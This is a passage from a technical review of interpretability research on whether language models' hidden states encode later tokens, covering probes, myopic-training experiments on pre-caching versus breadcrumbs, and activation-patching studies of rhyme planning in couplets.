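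These flat results could come from opposing effects that cancel out. EAGLE's drafter has about 3.4% as many weights as a 7-billion-parameter model but only 1.4% as many as the 70-billion-parameter one, where its single layer has to imitate a much longer computation. The larger model might offset this with more informative hidden states. Its text might also be more predictable, which would help because each model checks the drafts against its own continuation. The drafter also receives the next token and the states at all earlier positions, so even a clear rise in accuracy with model size would be weak evidence about any single state.

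### Probes on ordinary text

Training the same probe on ordinary text across a single family of models would test whether size generally makes later tokens easier to decode. The probes on Pile text come from three large models of different families. Pal and colleagues studied only GPT-J and recommend repeating their experiments on other models. On the artificial grammar, *Internal Planning in Language Models* found the same rapid decay with distance in a model more than twice as large, but its normalised curves couldn't show an increase in the total amount of information.

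*CLP* (Xie and Zhou, 2026) comes closest to measuring how accuracy changes with model size. Xie and Zhou trained small nonlinear heads on frozen Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using 20,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With heads for offsets 2 and 3, they report an accuracy of 60% for the smallest model, 14.5% for the middle one and 14.4% for the largest. With a head for offset 2 alone, the two larger models reached 18.1% and 18.0%. They conclude that accuracy falls as models grow.

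The paper's figures are too inconsistent to show that accuracy falls as models get larger. Elsewhere, the paper reports head accuracy of about 64% with heads up to offset 3 and 58% with heads up to offset 4, apparently for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the 60% for the smallest model comes from the same kind of measurement, there may be no drop at all. It is also unlikely that model size would cut accuracy by three quarters between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and then make no difference up to 7 billion. The speed measurements are puzzling too, because always accepting two tokens per pass made generation only 6% faster when it should have nearly doubled the speed.

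No study has yet directly measured how accuracy changes with model size. The Pythia models would suit such a study because they share a tokeniser and training text. Every model should be tested on the same positions. In their study of the word after "a" or "an", Kim and Lee kept only examples that the model being tested had predicted correctly. This filter would probably give larger models a harder test, because they predict harder words correctly.

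The probe itself shouldn't grow with the model. Hidden states have 1,024 numbers in Pythia 410M and 2,560 in Pythia 2.8B, so an ordinary vocabulary probe would have two and a half times as many weights for the larger model. One could first compress every state to the same length:

$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = \mathrm{softmax}(B A h_t^l)$$

Here $A$ turns the state into 512 numbers. $B$ contains nearly all the weights and is the same size for every model. Training would take several million positions.

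Finally, the probe's score should be set against what each model can work out for itself. At offset 2, marginalisation provides this on a subset of the positions. If $H$ is the entropy of the token frequencies, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ the probe's cross-entropy and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ that of the marginalised prediction, the share that the probe recovers is

$$R = \frac{H - \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}}{H - \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}.$$

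Suppose $H$ is 9 bits. In a small model, marginalisation reaches 7 bits and the probe reaches 8, so the probe recovers 1 of 2 bits, or half. In a larger model, marginalisation reaches 6 bits and the probe reaches 7.5, so the probe recovers 1.5 of 3 bits, which is still half. The larger model predicts better, and the probe improves by half a bit, but the share of the prediction that can be read from one state stays the same. If the probe had reached 6.75 bits in the larger model, that share would have risen to 75%.

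Even a rising share could come from the bigram shortcut, since a larger model's hidden state predicts the next token more reliably. If every probe also received the actual next token, the right comparison would be the model's ordinary prediction with that token added to its input. This comparison needs no marginalisation and could cover every test position.

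## Whether the model stores this information for later use

A successful decoder shows that a hidden state contains information about a later token, but not why the information is there or whether the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many later tokens from its hidden states, even though the task requires no planning.

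In the example "Madison Square Garden is located in", there are three separate claims to make about the state at "in":

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The state contains information about "York" | a decoder that beats a suitable baseline | why the information is there |
| Training put it there to help later positions | comparison with a model trained without that incentive | whether a particular prediction draws on it |
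| The model uses it when it writes "York" | changing or removing the state in the original run | whether it arose for that purpose |

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for why earlier hidden states help with later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes features at position $t$ that don't help predict the next token but will help at later positions. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token happen to help at later positions too.

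Suppose the state at "in" encodes that the text is about an arena in New York. This information would be a breadcrumb, because it helps the model predict "New" and then "York". Also encoding the year the arena opened would be pre-caching, because the year doesn't help predict "New" but might come up in the next sentence.

Pre-caching can arise because training adjusts the computation at each position partly for the sake of later ones. To separate the two influences, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model's weights, with all copies equal. If $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, the gradient that training follows is

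$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction. They exist because position $j$ attends to the hidden states at position $i$. If the model predicts "York" badly at "New", training propagates the error back through attention to the state at "in" and adjusts the weights so that this state would have helped more with that prediction.

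Myopic training removes the terms with $j > i$. Each position still attends to the earlier hidden states, but training treats those states as fixed. The model can therefore learn to read them, but it isn't trained to make them more useful for later positions. Wu and colleagues call the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap. The smaller the gap, the stronger the evidence for breadcrumbs over pre-caching.

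### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation clearly pays. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n.$$

The model only has to copy $x_n$ when the switch is off, but it has to add the sines of the ten previous numbers when the switch is on. An efficient solution computes $\sin(10\,x_n)$ in the first layer at every position, even though the output at position $n$ doesn't depend on it. The second layer then only has to add ten of these values. Otherwise, a single layer would have to compute all ten sines at once.

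The table gives the losses, divided by $p$. For reference, a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solve the task, while the myopic ones do little better than always answering zero. Linear probes also found $\sin(10\,x_n)$ in the first-layer states of the ordinary models. The probes couldn't have computed it themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10\,x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship. The model learned to compute these values even at $p = 0.01$, where the switch stays off for the next ten positions about 90% of the time and most of the values are never used.

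### Language and multiplication

For ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. They compared ordinary and myopic training with a version that could not read earlier positions at all:

| GPT-2 version | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

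Reading earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit remains when training does not reward preparing for later tokens. On text from books, the myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one near the beginning of a sequence, where there is little earlier text to use, and worse after that.

The gap could be small even if the ordinary model prepares a lot, because preparation could lower accuracy on the next token and raise it at later positions, with little net effect on the loss. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained another GPT-2 that reads its earlier hidden states from the frozen ordinary model. This version can use all its computation to predict the next token because the ordinary model does any preparation. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparation seems to reduce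 the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with both kinds of training. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models and that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

The evidence that the gap grows with model size is less direct than the GPT-2 result. The 10 million training passages were too few to train the larger Pythia models from scratch, so myopic fine-tuning started from published checkpoints that had already been trained in the ordinary way. If the larger models needed longer to adapt, their gap would look bigger than it would after full myopic training. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't detect preparation for tokens further ahead.

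The gap was much larger for multiplication. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 10 million problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Both the ordinary and myopic models were almost perfect when either number had at most three digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers exactly right and the myopic model got 26%.

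In a related test, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. Padding them to ten digits instead of five made the ordinary model more accurate and the myopic model less accurate. On pairs of five-digit numbers, the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. They suggest that the ordinary model uses the positions of the extra zeros for intermediate calculations. Myopic training doesn't reward these calculations, because they don't help to predict the next zero. So the balance between pre-caching and breadcrumbs depends on the task as well as on model size.

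### Features that arise because positions share weights

A feature can also appear at a position where it helps predict neither the next token nor any later one. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if a computation helps at one position, the model may carry it out at others too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this third explanation "circuit sharing" in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

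They measured all three routes in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of squares that didn't affect which next moves were legal, though less accurately than for squares that did. For the squares that didn't, the training signal from the next move had no detectable influence. The influence of later moves was positive (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05), but circuit sharing appeared to contribute more (2.93 to 9.91). So even if a feature is useless for predicting the next token, the model may not have computed it for later use.

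Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on TinyStories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap of 0.76 is over six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the two methods cut the gradient at different places. To attend to an earlier state, a model multiplies it by two matrices, which produce its key and its value. Wu and colleagues cut the gradient before this step, so the matrices could still learn from later predictions. Rofin and colleagues cut it after this step, which also limits how well the model learns to read earlier states and may explain some of their larger gap.

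Their test on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model, bears more directly on decoding. They used a trained dictionary that breaks hidden states into features, removed one feature at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $d_k$ is the change at offset $k$, measured as a KL divergence, the ratio

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{k \ge 2} d_k}{d_1}$$

is high for features that mainly affect later tokens. They then trained linear maps to predict later tokens, much like the hidden-state probes of Future Lens, and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance tested, features with a high $Q$ tended to matter *less* to the maps. The maps relied more on features that serve the next token.

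Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result also fits the bigram shortcut, because a linear map using that shortcut would give more weight to features for the next token even if other features contained a separate, prepared "York". The result is therefore better evidence of what linear maps use than of everything the model stores.

### Replacing the state at a line break

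Testing whether a model uses information requires changing its hidden states and watching what it writes. Ma and Rui did this with the rhyming couplets on which they had trained their probes. The method, activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a first line that ends in "fear" and save the hidden state at the line break after one layer.
2. Run it on the same line ending in "fright", and overwrite the state at that layer and position with the saved one.
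3. Let the model finish the couplet and check whether the second line rhymes with "fear".

They repeated this for every layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was near zero at every layer, although probes had decoded the rhyme word from the line break in both models. Gemma-3-27B was an exception, with up to 63% of completions taking on the new rhyme.

Patching one layer could fail because the layers above attend to "fright" again and restore the original rhyme. Ma and Rui therefore also replaced the states in all layers at once. The percentages of completions that switched were:

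| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7% at the line break. The others evidently rely on the last word of the first line, which stays available throughout the second line.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word redirected 57% of completions, while changing the whole state redirected 63%. Changing randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

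A model may use the line break even if patching it has a near-zero effect. The original last word is still in the text, so the model may use both positions and rely on the word when they conflict. Patching the line break while blocking attention to the last word would test this.

A successful insertion is similarly limited as evidence, because the inserted state may influence the model in ways that the original state did not. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the rhyme information at the line break may matter only when someone inserts it artificially.

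### Other interventions on couplets and articles

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters using a different intervention. They averaged the hidden states of many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to a single state. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. These results agree with Ma and Rui's on which position matters in Gemma 3 27B and in the Qwen3 and Llama models.

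Maar and colleagues also blocked attention in Gemma 3 27B. The model still rhymed well when later positions couldn't attend to the line break alone or to the last word alone, but not when both were blocked. So the state at the line break isn't necessary for the rhyme, even in the model where patching it works best.

Switching the model from one rhyming word to another was harder than changing the rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to switch between "night" and "light" at the line break, the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The hidden state at the line break may therefore represent a sound more than a particular token.

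All the models show the effect at the last word, but it is weak evidence of preparation. A model could generate most of the second line without using the rhyme and then attend back to "fright" to choose the ending. In that case, changing the state at "fright" would still change the ending. Hanna and Ameisen describe a mechanism of this kind in the larger Qwen3 models, where features that mark the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the rhyme sound.

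Preparation should also affect the words leading up to the rhyme, but the two papers report different results on this. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it had made it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme and found that the new rhyme was as likely after the original words as after the words written under steering. They conclude that these models do little to prepare the rest of the line for the rhyme, although they report signs of short-range preparation in larger models, such as writing "in the" before "night".

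The papers agree more closely on "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues changed the choice of article in all 23 models by steering them towards a noun that needed the other form. Hanna and Ameisen found that removing the features for "accountant" in Qwen3 models made "an" less likely, and that amplifying the features where a model had failed made "an" more likely. In these cases, a representation of the noun (offset 2) helps to produce the article (offset 1).

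This is good evidence that the model uses the information, but it isn't pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense. Representing "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, so even myopic training would reward it. A model can therefore use information about a later token without having stored it for later.

Probes alone can't show whether a model stores this information for later use. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) treats its probes' success at predicting features of upcoming responses as evidence of planning, and reports that this ability grows with model size within each of four model families. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can decode information the model never uses. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write the later token and shapes the words before it.

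### What a Future Lens transplant shows

A Future Lens transplant is also an intervention, but it changes a different run from the one that produced the state. If the transplant makes the model write "York" in the second run, then the state at "in" can steer that run. In the original run, the model may produce "York" without using that state, because it can attend directly to "Madison Square Garden" when it reaches "New". The learned prompt makes the two runs even less alike, because it was trained to draw later tokens out of the state.

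Later positions attend only to states from layers below the last, so information about "York" in the last-layer state at "in" can affect later tokens only through the choice of "New". Medusa's heads and the probes in *LightMTP* read these last-layer states. The same information may also be present in lower layers, where later positions can attend to it, but decoding from the last layer doesn't show whether it is.

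Testing whether the original run relies on the state at "in" requires intervening in that run. "The Superdome is located in" also continues with "New", but then with "Orleans". Copying its states at "in" into the Madison Square Garden text, while keeping "New" as the next token, would show whether those states can make "Orleans" more likely when the model can still attend to the original words. Blocking attention from "New" to "in" would test whether the model needs that position. If "York" remained just as likely, this run didn't depend on it, however accurately a decoder could predict "York" from the state there.
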